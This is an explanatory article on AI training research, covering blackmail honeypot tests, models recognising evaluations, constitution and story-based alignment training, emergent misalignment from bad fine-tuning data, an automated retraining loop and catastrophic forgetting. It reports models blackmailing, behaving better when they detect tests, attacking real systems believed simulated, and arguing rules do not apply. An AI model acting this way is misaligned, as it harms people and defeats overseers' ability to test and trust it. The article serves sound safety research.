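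When Zhang and colleagues removed the threat, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior fell to 1.9 percent, and when they removed the opportunity, it fell to 0.7 percent. The combination of threat and opportunity that had produced blackmail in older models therefore still affected Sonnet 4.5, despite its near-perfect score on the blackmail test. Even so, its rate was the third lowest of the ten models, compared with 62.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a result for Sonnet 4, we can't tell how much training on similar scenarios contributed to this relatively low rate.

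### How a narrow fix hides a broad fault

The blackmail test, in which Claude reads emails about Kyle's affair, is useful because it may show how the model behaves in other dilemmas that nobody has thought to test. Claude will probably never encounter this exact scenario outside testing.

Suppose a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time in each of 1,000 kinds of dilemma, and its developers can test only three. At first, the misbehavior rate on those three is a fair estimate of the rate on the other 997. If the developers then train on close copies of the three until the rate on those three reaches zero, and nothing else changes, the model still misbehaves in 19.9 percent of cases overall, but the test no longer detects it.

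A model can also learn to recognise tests. Anthropic's safety report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Willison, withheld the full results of the blackmail tests and two similar families of scenarios because the model, like Sonnet 4.5 before it, often remarked that it was in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that represented the fake blackmail emails as artificial. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the model less often mentioned being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

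So part of Sonnet 4.5's good score may have depended on recognising the test. That probably doesn't explain all of the model's progress, because it also improved in tests that it could not have told apart from ordinary use, as Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Treating a situation as artificial can also cause harm directly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems because it had reasoned that they were simulated.

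Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For the newest models this is weak evidence, because Anthropic published the scenario before training them and their training data may have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose original training predated the publication.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training directly on the failing cases sensible for narrow faults, such as a specific jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safety training). The known cases make up most of the problem there, so developers mainly need to fix those. If the benefits assistant gets only one number wrong, its developers can reasonably train on questions about that number.

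### Reasons, or just better replies?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a reply matter more than the action it takes. Their ablations rule out several other explanations, but they can't fully separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of replies that are better in general.

The results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the amount of data isn't the explanation.

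Varying the prompts helps somewhat. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety chats. The model improved slightly faster on the honeypots, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for answering them. But the advice set without the final rewrite had equally varied prompts and still left the failure rate at 19 percent.

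Similarity to the model's own writing doesn't explain the results either. Chen and colleagues had suggested that CodeGen learned well from repaired programs because the programs resembled its own output, but in Anthropic's experiments, Claude's filtered but unedited replies were the least effective. The two results are compatible because the repaired programs also solved problems CodeGen had gotten wrong, while Claude's replies mostly showed it doing what it already did. A light edit may work best when it supplies exactly what the model was missing.

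The remaining explanation is the content of the replies, but the rewriting changed the actions as well as the reasons. The AI that refused to falsify data also planned to object through the proper channels, which is better than simply not cheating. To isolate the effect of the reasons, a team would have to train on replies that recommend the same actions and differ only in whether they explain them.

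De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried something close to this with small Qwen models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems with boxed final answers. They wanted it to box its answers to all other questions too. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3 percent of the time. When each training reply began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it did so 94.5 percent of the time.

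Much of the apparent effect of giving a reason can come from adding almost any sentence. An irrelevant opening sentence ("This is one question from a larger set of problems.") also raised the figure to 62.5 percent, and other filler sentences raised it to between 21.5 and 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Perhaps the model learned to open every answer with the sentence, which then prompted it to add a box.

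The researchers also trained a model on advice that took animal suffering into account. A comparison set kept the same recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them. On 200 new prompts, the model trained with the original reasons showed more concern for animals. The scoring favoured this result, though, because the judge looked for expressions of concern, and the comparison set had lost most of them.

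Khursheed and colleagues found much less benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations. One gave no reason for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from America's interests. The resulting models differed little in misbehaviour, honesty or ability. In a version of the blackmail tests, none did clearly better than the original model, and two did somewhat worse.

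This comparison differs from Anthropic's. Khursheed and colleagues instructed the model during training to consider the constitution while it reasoned, so even the version whose constitution gave no reasons learned to think about its rules. They also trained only one model per constitution, and national interest is an unusual basis for a rule about honesty. Their results still show that adding a justification to a rule doesn't automatically make a model follow it in new situations.

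### Teaching with documents and stories

A model can also learn principles without any example conversations. Anthropic had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Anthropic then trained a model on these texts before the usual fine-tuning on chats. Training on a large collection that emphasized stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the texts weren't about blackmail.

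The method needs far more text than difficult advice does. Training on one collection of over 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent, and results were still improving with collection size at 350 million. The comparison is rough because these experiments started from models that had not been through Claude's full training.

Kutasov and colleagues also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The chats taught the contents of the constitution less well than the documents did. The team suspects that a model learns facts more easily from documents because most of its knowledge came from them. Training on chats about unfamiliar facts might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

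Anthropic added about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The stories reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

### How long the fix lasts and what it costs

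Developers usually keep training a model after fixing a fault, and later training can undo the fix. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a smaller Claude model. Copies trained on constitutional documents and good replies stayed ahead of the other copies throughout another round of reinforcement learning. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the fix.

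Fixes hold up less well when the rewards don't depend on how the model behaves. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), small Qwen models learned from demonstrations of honest persuasion and then from rewards based only on the outcome. They soon returned to improper tactics, though some still behaved better than models trained without the demonstrations.

Khursheed and colleagues went further and rewarded their models for breaking the rules by answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests and the original model to 82 percent, but by the end the rates were almost the same. Learning to reason about rules had evidently also made the models better at producing excuses for breaking them. In 92 percent of the constitution-trained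 models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent of the original model's harmful answers.

Further training can partly undo a fix, even when the new training data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become less prone to misbehaviour after training on replies from Claude. They then trained it on its own answers to ordinary requests. At the worst point, it had lost 88 percent of the improvement, compared with 39 percent for a version that had first been trained on documents. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

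Kutasov and colleagues report no scores for coding, mathematics or everyday conversation, so it is unclear whether the fix weakened those abilities. In the Qwen model, training on Claude's replies lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mixing in from the start the model's own answers to unrelated requests recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the improvement in behaviour. Another Claude model's answers to the same requests did not restore the accuracy, so it seems to matter that the replayed text comes from the model itself.

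OpenAI has measured such side effects in more detail, in a model trained with rewards instead of written replies. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of the model's usual training with health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. As with difficult advice, the good conduct carried over to very different settings. The model did better than one given only the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

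In a version that covered many subjects, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. On the 16 tests that used data from real conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked. The dilemmas alone were therefore not enough to produce the gains, just as Anthropic's advice prompts had achieved little without the rewritten replies. The model's scores in science, mathematics and coding did not fall, but the share of requests it refused in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

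## Retraining on noisy logs: wrong corrections and release checks

The log of a busy product contains questions that make no sense, failures that nobody reviewed, and corrections by people who misread the question. A team that retrains every few weeks will probably train on some of these, so it needs to look for bad examples before training and test each new model for problems before releasing it.

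Fastino Labs tries to do both with Pioneer Agent, its automated loop for small models. Atreja and colleagues tested it on AdaptFT-Bench, a set of simulated logs with deliberate errors. The company also sells the loop as a service, and tells customers in its launch announcement, *Introducing Pioneer*, that models "improve over time without any human intervention".

### Starting again from the base model

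The agent is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools for searching logs, building datasets and training models. It groups the failures by cause and sets aside any that training can't fix, such as those caused by a faulty prompt. For each remaining group, it writes new questions of the same kind and tries them on the deployed model to confirm that the weakness is systematic.

One test case was a model that sorts requests from CLINC150, a public dataset, into 30 categories. Of 40 questions about flight status that it got wrong, it had labeled 39 as "time", apparently because they begin with "how long". The agent pairs each difficult correction with a similar request from another category, so that the model doesn't learn to label every "how long" question as flight status.

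The team trains each new model from the original base model rather than the version in use. If a specialist's reply turns out to be wrong, the team can delete it before training the next model, which will then be unaffected by it. If the team had kept training the same model, the reply's effect would still be in the weights.

The drawback is that the base model has none of the earlier fine-tuning, and replay adds back only 10 to 20 percent of the previous training set. On the simulated logs, the agent avoids this problem by training on all the data it has accepted so far.

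A new model can replace the old one only if it has at most two regressions and gets at least 96 percent of the logged failures right. If an attempt scores worse than the one before, the agent rolls back to the earlier data and settings instead of adding examples to compensate. The agent may lower the 96 percent threshold if it decides that training can't fix the remaining failures, though a cautious team would have a person approve that change.

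### A maths model retrained three times

For the maths scenario, Atreja and colleagues altered questions from GSM8K and had Qwen3-8B answer them. An invented example is "Sam has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does he have?" If the alteration only misspells "apples", the answer is still 7, and training on the question can teach the model to handle typos. If it changes "buys" to "doesn't buy", 7 is wrong. Atreja and colleagues call such questions poisonous, along with gibberish and attempts to manipulate the model.

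The logs arrived in three stages of about 440 entries each, and the share of poisonous entries grew from stage to stage. The "naive" method trained on every entry. About 30 percent of the failures on noisy questions had no correction, so in those cases the model trained on its own wrong answers. About half of the poisonous questions had a wrong correction. The agent's method left out the poisonous questions, added near misses and allowed two attempts per stage.

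| Training data | Poisonous share | Accuracy, training on everything | Accuracy, curated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| After stage 1 | 15% | 62.6% | 77.6% |
| After stage 2 | 25% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| After stage 3 | 40% | 64.7% | 81.2% |

The naive model lost nine points in a single stage. With about 400 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model's score didn't fall further as the share of poisonous questions rose from 15 to 40 percent.

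Filtering explains only part of the final 16.5-point gap. The curated loop was 4.3 points ahead before any noisy logs arrived, and it also had more attempts and could roll back. If the naive method had kept its old model whenever the new one scored worse, it would have stayed at 71.6 percent, and the gap would have been almost seven points smaller.

The agent may also have had help that a real log wouldn't provide. Atreja and colleagues give an example database query that groups failures by a field called "perturbations_applied". If the agent had that field during the benchmark, it could see how each question had been altered. In a real product, it would have to work this out from the question.

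### What the 43 points measure

The paper's abstract states that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points". That figure is the final gap between the two methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the naive model's own score fell by less than one point.

| Scenario | Naive, start → end | Curated, start → end | Gap, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 71.6 → 64.7 | 75.9 → 81.2 | 4.3 → 16.5 |
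| GSM8K, Llama | 19.8 → 14.5 | 27.8 → 34.8 | 8.0 → 20.3 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 52.9 → 55.8 | 74.2 → 78.4 | 21.3 → 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 34.0 → 33.1 | 73.5 → 76.1 | 39.5 → 43.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.4 → 72.5 | 89.0 → 90.3 | 14.6 → 17.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 10.9 → 6.5 | 38.9 → 43.1 | 28.0 → 36.6 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 21.7 → 16.8 | 35.6 → 41.4 | 13.9 → 24.6 |

(The summary scores measure overlap with a reference in pairs of consecutive words. The others are percentages of right answers.)

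No naive model ended more than seven points below its own starting score, and the one for science questions improved. In five of the seven scenarios, more than half of the final gap existed before training on the noisy logs. That part of the gap reflects how well each method trained on clean data. Fastino Labs' launch announcement correctly describes the 43 points as a final performance gap.

### Can perfect corrections make noisy logs safe?

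In a separate test on the maths questions, Atreja and colleagues took the correction for every training example from an answer key (an "oracle" correction). This should show whether unfiltered logs do harm even when reviewers make no mistakes.

| Training for Qwen3-8B | All 572 questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Everything, 40% poisonous | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
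| Everything, 60% poisonous | 64.3% | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| Failures plus random clean questions | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Clean data only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Curated by the agent | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Unfiltered retraining produced only about half the gain of clean data. The agent's selection beat clean data by one point, or about six questions, which could easily be chance. It did slightly worse than clean data on noisy questions, so there is little evidence here that training on typos and other harmless noise made the model more robust.

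It is also unclear whether the oracle's answers were right. Atreja and colleagues describe a poisonous question in which "bought" had become "didn't buy" but the answer key still assumed the purchase. They also count a reviewer's correction as wrong if it answers the altered question as written. By that standard, 7 would still be the right answer even though Sam doesn't buy the apples.

If the oracle used such answers, some of its "perfect" corrections were wrong, and the test doesn't show that right answers to strange questions do harm. The same problem could affect the three-stage results, because a model that answered the altered questions sensibly might lose marks. For a company retraining on its own log, it is safest to leave out questions whose meaning is in doubt.

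### Training and testing on the same failures

The paper's other headline result comes from the CLINC150 model, which Fastino Labs ran on its own platform without adding noise. According to the abstract, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 99.3 percent, but the two figures come from different sets of questions. The old model correctly answered 2,546 of all 2,999 questions, which is 84.9 percent. The new model correctly answered 450 of the 453 questions that the old model had gotten wrong, which is 99.3 percent.

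The new model also kept 197 of 198 previously right answers. If that sample is representative, the new model would get about 99.5 percent of the 2,999 questions right, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the result on the old log. But the problem is that the same failures were used for both training and testing. Atreja and colleagues define the evaluation set in this mode as all logged failures and build the training set from corrected versions of them. They don't mention setting aside any CLINC150 failures.

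If the new model had memorised the 453 corrections and otherwise stayed the same, it would have scored nearly 100 percent on both the failures and the regression set, but it would still get only about 85 percent of new questions right. It probably learned more than that, since the near misses taught it to distinguish categories it had confused, but the published figures can't show how much. *Introducing Pioneer* gives the result as "99.3% accuracy on intent classification", which customers will take as accuracy on new questions.

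The seven simulated scenarios are better in this respect, because 30 percent of each stage's log was kept for testing only. A company could do the same with its failures. If it has 30 logged questions about leave in Ontario, it can train on 20 and test on the other 10.

Rollback did help on CLINC150. The agent added 17 examples to fix two of the three remaining errors, but the score on the failures fell to 98.5 percent, a loss of about four answers, so the agent went back to the earlier model. The third error was a mistake in the dataset, where a question about the weather was labelled as one about how long a replacement card takes.

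In another case study, the F1 score of a model that finds names in news text rose from 0.345 to 0.810. The agent had also switched to a larger model and raised the confidence threshold for reporting a name to 0.99, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

### How much a limit of two regressions catches

The limit is two regressions whatever the size of the regression set, so a small set is easy to pass. The table shows the chance that a bad model passes, assuming the regression set is a random sample of the questions the old model answered correctly.

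| Share of right answers the new model breaks | 30 questions | 198 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 81% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

With 30 questions, a model that breaks one in twenty right answers will usually pass. With 1,000, the rule will block nearly every model that breaks one in a hundred, even if it fixes far more than it breaks. On CLINC150, one of 198 questions regressed, which suggests about 13 regressions among all 2,546 right answers, though the true number could plausibly be around 70.

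Repeated attempts also weaken the check. A model that breaks 3 percent of answers has a 6 percent chance of passing a 198-question check. If the agent trains ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 47 percent. A team can guard against this by keeping a second regression set that it uses only once, on the model it intends to release.

Fastino Labs' agent also tests each new model on the previous version's evaluation set to check that the last round's fixes still work. But the check goes back only one version, so an error fixed several versions ago could return without causing a test failure.

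### Alexa's file of past incidents

Amazon had already dealt with recurring errors by keeping examples of past incidents. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model, with about 12 million parameters, that chose which service should handle a request to the voice assistant Alexa. The model retrained itself regularly on signs of user satisfaction. Each update could improve average performance and still break something that mattered to a few users.

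When someone reported a defect, engineers first added a handwritten rule that bypassed the model. They also saved examples of the wrong choice and the choice the model should have made. The team had about 50 examples from 10 to 15 incidents. It used two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and made sure each incident was similarly represented in both sets.

Fifty examples can easily have too little effect on training when mixed with some 90 million ordinary ones, so Amazon gave the fifty 20% of the total weight in the loss. It also trained on many copies of each of the fifty, with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the request. Without the noise, the fixes generalised poorly to the test examples.

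Before every release, the software tested the new model on the saved examples. A failure mattered only if the request would reach the model instead of a handwritten rule. The software added the probability of a wrong choice to the probability of reaching the model and subtracted one, which gives the lowest possible chance that both happen. If a wrong choice is 99 percent certain but only 5 percent of such requests reach the model, the result is 0.04, and the failure is of little concern. If 90 percent reach it, the result is 0.89, and the software is likely to block the release.

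One update fixed 70 percent of the training examples that had been failing, and the new model handled all of the test examples correctly. However, there were very few examples. Ahuja and colleagues report success rates of 71.42 percent for one kind of example and 66.6 percent for the other, which would fit 5 out of 7 and 2 out of 3. In a trial with real customers, average satisfaction barely changed, from 87.81 percent to 87.80. That rules out broad damage but not damage to a few users, which is why Amazon saved individual incidents.

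Saved incidents can also go out of date. If the company raises its Ontario limit from 60 weeks to 62, a test that still lists 60 as the correct answer will block a model that correctly answers 62. Somebody has to review the file whenever a policy changes. Amazon found it hard to decide when to retire old examples.

### Correcting the corrections

A team can also try to repair its reference replies. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained large models on replies from smaller, error-prone ones. The large models picked up some of the errors. Their replies were better than the ones they had learned from, but clearly worse than those of models trained on correct replies.

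A trained model is often better than its training data, so it can suggest replacement replies. Ye and colleagues split the data in half, trained one model on each half, and had each model answer the questions in the other half, because a single model trained on everything would tend to repeat the errors it had memorised. A small model or a person then compared the old and new replies and kept whichever looked better. After replacing at most 15 percent of the replies, the team retrained from the base model and repeated the process.

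This improved the models over several rounds in mathematics, database programming and following instructions safely, but only by single-digit percentage points. DPO on the same kind of comparisons gave little or no improvement. It learned the mistakes in the comparisons when the drift penalty was weak, and couldn't move the model far enough from the errors of its first training when the penalty was strong. Replacing replies without any comparison made the models worse.

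Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better reply more than half the time. This is true if the old and new replies are right equally often. In general, let $a$ be the share of old replies that are right, $b$ the share of new ones, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the right reply when only one of the two is right. If errors in the old and new replies are independent, the data improve when

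$$q\,(1-a)\,b > (1-q)\,a\,(1-b)$$

If 60 percent of the old replies and 70 percent of the new ones are right, $q$ only has to exceed 0.39. But if specialists wrote the old replies and 90 percent are right, compared with 80 percent of the model's, $q$ has to exceed 0.69. With a weaker judge, the process would replace good replies with bad ones more often than the reverse. It is therefore best suited to correcting replies from hurried or unqualified reviewers, and it can't settle cases where qualified experts disagree.

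The team also tested the method on 1,000 replies by paid workers, who had a minute or two to write each one. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. The model described the machine-learning method of that name, and another worker chose the model's version. Two rounds of such replacements improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

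For the benefits assistant, the model's alternative reply is probably more useful for flagging a possible error in a specialist's correction than for replacing the correction. If a specialist typed 6 weeks instead of 60, a model trained on the other corrections may still write 60, and a second specialist can check which is right.

### Replies that are wrong on purpose

The worst results come from training on deliberately bad replies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

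Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss them. Training on risky financial advice also raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

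Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three-quarters of the code was. The team tested only a few mixtures and one set of questions, so lower fractions aren't necessarily safe.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. One pattern, which they named a "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it was stronger in all the misaligned models. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them misbehave less. The likely explanation resembles the toy model of parental leave, where one weight affected every leave question. Playing a bad character makes all the wrong answers more probable at once, so training strengthens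 that character, which then also appears in answers on other subjects.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Such patterns might serve as a release check, because in OpenAI's experiments the toxic persona pattern grew noticeably stronger when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the model still passed the behavioural tests.

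The damage was easy to repair, at least on those tests. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained even after 180 steps.

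Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment learned from bad data can survive further training on good data. After 10,000 good chat examples, a model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 0.41 percent, about ten times as high. Mixing good and bad data in training hid the problem in the same way. A model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

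If one reviewer's bad corrections all concerned parental leave, a regression set about payroll and holidays might miss their effects. This is a reason to write some release tests in the style of the training data.

These experiments show that bad reference replies can cause misalignment, but training on correct answers to the same kinds of questions didn't. Ordinary human mistakes also seem much less dangerous than deliberate ones. When Wang and colleagues trained on flawed mathematics solutions and vulnerable code written by people, the results were only slightly and inconsistently worse than with good human examples, and the toxic persona stayed mostly inactive.

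Training on human-written replies, even correct ones, sometimes made GPT-4o incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps, and a few of its muddled answers counted as misaligned. Having GPT-4o reword the replies very lightly before training reduced the problem.

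## Nutrition assistants: what domain training takes away

Training on correct replies can still damage a model if the replies are all of one kind. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of a meal from a description. One of them, Qwen3-8B, recognised 99.6 percent of queries unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 10.7 percent afterwards. In the researchers' example, a fine-tuned model answers "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

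### Forty thousand meals and nothing else

The researchers trained all of each model's weights in ten passes over 40,000 meal descriptions. The prompt told the model to explain its estimate in the language of the description and, if the input wasn't food, to say so and enter zeros. But every training description was in English and about food, so the models could reach a low loss while ignoring both instructions.

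The table shows averages for the three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E4B). The error is the average of the mistakes in carbohydrate, fat and protein (in grams) and energy (in kilocalories). The last column shows results for the researchers' remedy, which uses both models.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on English meals | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Error on meals in other languages | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
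| Replies in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Non-food queries recognised | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

Fine-tuning more than halved the error on meals described in English, and the skill carried over to other languages, but the explanations were now almost always in English.

The last two rows come from a crude check that searched only for "contributes about" or "contribute about", wording suggested in the prompt for describing a meal. A model that invented numbers but phrased them differently would pass, so the high scores are less certain than the low ones.

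The researchers tested non-food queries only inside the nutrition prompt, so Qwen3-8B may still recognise a greeting elsewhere. It may have learned only to treat anything in this prompt as a meal. Users of a nutrition app get the same result either way, because every message goes through the prompt.

That explanation doesn't work for the 16 public maths and coding models in the same study, which were mostly given standard test prompts. Fine-tuning raised the maths models' average on a competition test from 11 to 56 percent, but their score for following instructions fell from 71 to 53 percent. The coding models' scores fell from 75 to 45 percent on the same instructions and from 96 to 62 percent on questions about an ongoing conversation.

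The nutrition models learned from an existing dataset rather than a failure log, but with the same cross-entropy loss that a team would use on corrected failures. The loss doesn't depend on where an example came from, so a log in which every correction has the same form could have a similar effect. If every benefits correction gives a number of weeks, the assistant might start giving one to employees who ask about something else. The damage may differ in size, though, because ten passes through 40,000 examples is far more training than a few hundred corrections would involve, and the researchers used no near misses or replay.

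Their remedy requires no further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, then the original model receives the question and that answer, with instructions to keep the numbers unless they contain an obvious error. When the original model received its own first answer instead, its error on English meals stayed at 36.6, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. The method can also help a stronger model. With estimates from the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the error of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's error alone.

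Getting a second answer from the original model requires running another model and takes longer. For English meals, the second answer roughly tripled the amount of text generated, from 415 to 1,238 tokens. For maths and coding, where the first answer includes long reasoning, it added at most 13 percent. The original model also tends to pass on harmful answers. When the first answer came from a model stripped of its refusals, 62 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 17 percent for the original model alone.

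### Drift from the old model

The main explanation for such losses is that the model's predictions drift on everything the new training leaves out. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model can learn something new without this drift.

Replay or a drift penalty can preserve the old predictions, but a company that downloads a model rarely has its original training data. Marek and colleagues therefore had the model write the replay text itself. In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, it lost the ability to do earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When it generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage and trained on those too, it could still do all of them.

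They also trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, on about 200,000 examples. For replay, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced text much like its original training data, such as the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

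The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data. But when Marek and colleagues used the ordinary fine-tuning loss on that text, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that this loss makes the model learn a new body of text, whereas the penalty only keeps its predictions as they were. Similarly, in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments with Qwen, replay restored the lost accuracy only when the model had written the text itself.

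Replay also reduced forgetting during fast training. Without replay, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps. In one test, a model with 205 million parameters learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with training of all its weights.

Replay stops working when a model has no capacity to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, using 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. This could matter to companies that choose small models to save money, since developers train some of these on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. However, most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so they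 don't show when a model with billions of parameters would reach its limit.

### Learning from the model's own replies

Models also seem to forget less when the new behaviour comes from their own replies, as it does in reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and attributed the difference to training on the model's own replies (on-policy data). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. A model can usually learn a new task in many ways, and learning from its own attempts favours the ones that change it least. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the replies developers supply, even if they are very unlike its own.

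*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* also tests 11 public maths models trained with reinforcement learning. They scored an average of 42.6 percent for following instructions, compared with 42.8 percent for the models they came from. The maths models trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost almost 19 points on the same test. However, the comparison is uneven because the reinforcement learning began with models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long reasoning. These starting models scored only 37 or 59 percent, so they may have had less instruction-following ability to lose.

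A specialist's reply is off-policy, even if it is only a light edit of the assistant's draft. To get on-policy data, a team could have the assistant answer the question many times and train it on an answer the specialist approves. This is practical only if the assistant is sometimes right. If 2 percent of its answers give the correct figure of 60 weeks, the specialist will have to read about 50 to find one.

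### When forgetting is something else

A model can score lower without having lost an ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned four models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and traced most of the apparent forgetting to causes other than lost ability.

Some of the apparent losses came from the format of the answers. All 12 fine-tuned versions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared lost about 3 points on common-sense questions. When they asked 300 of these questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. In maths, their Qwen model seemed to fall from 92.9 to 83.3 percent after fine-tuning, but 18 percent of its replies lacked the final answer line that the prompt had requested, compared with 3 percent for the original. Among replies that included the line, the fine-tuned model got 95.8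 percent right and the original 96.0 percent. That comparison may overstate the fine-tuned model's accuracy, because it could have left out the line mostly on hard questions.

Faulty scoring can also favour the new model. One scoring program took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could be marked wrong. This error gave a fine-tuned model a false lead of almost 30 points over the more verbose original.

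Chance also affects the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some starting values. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. A team that trains only once and sees a five-point drop can't tell whether its corrections caused it.

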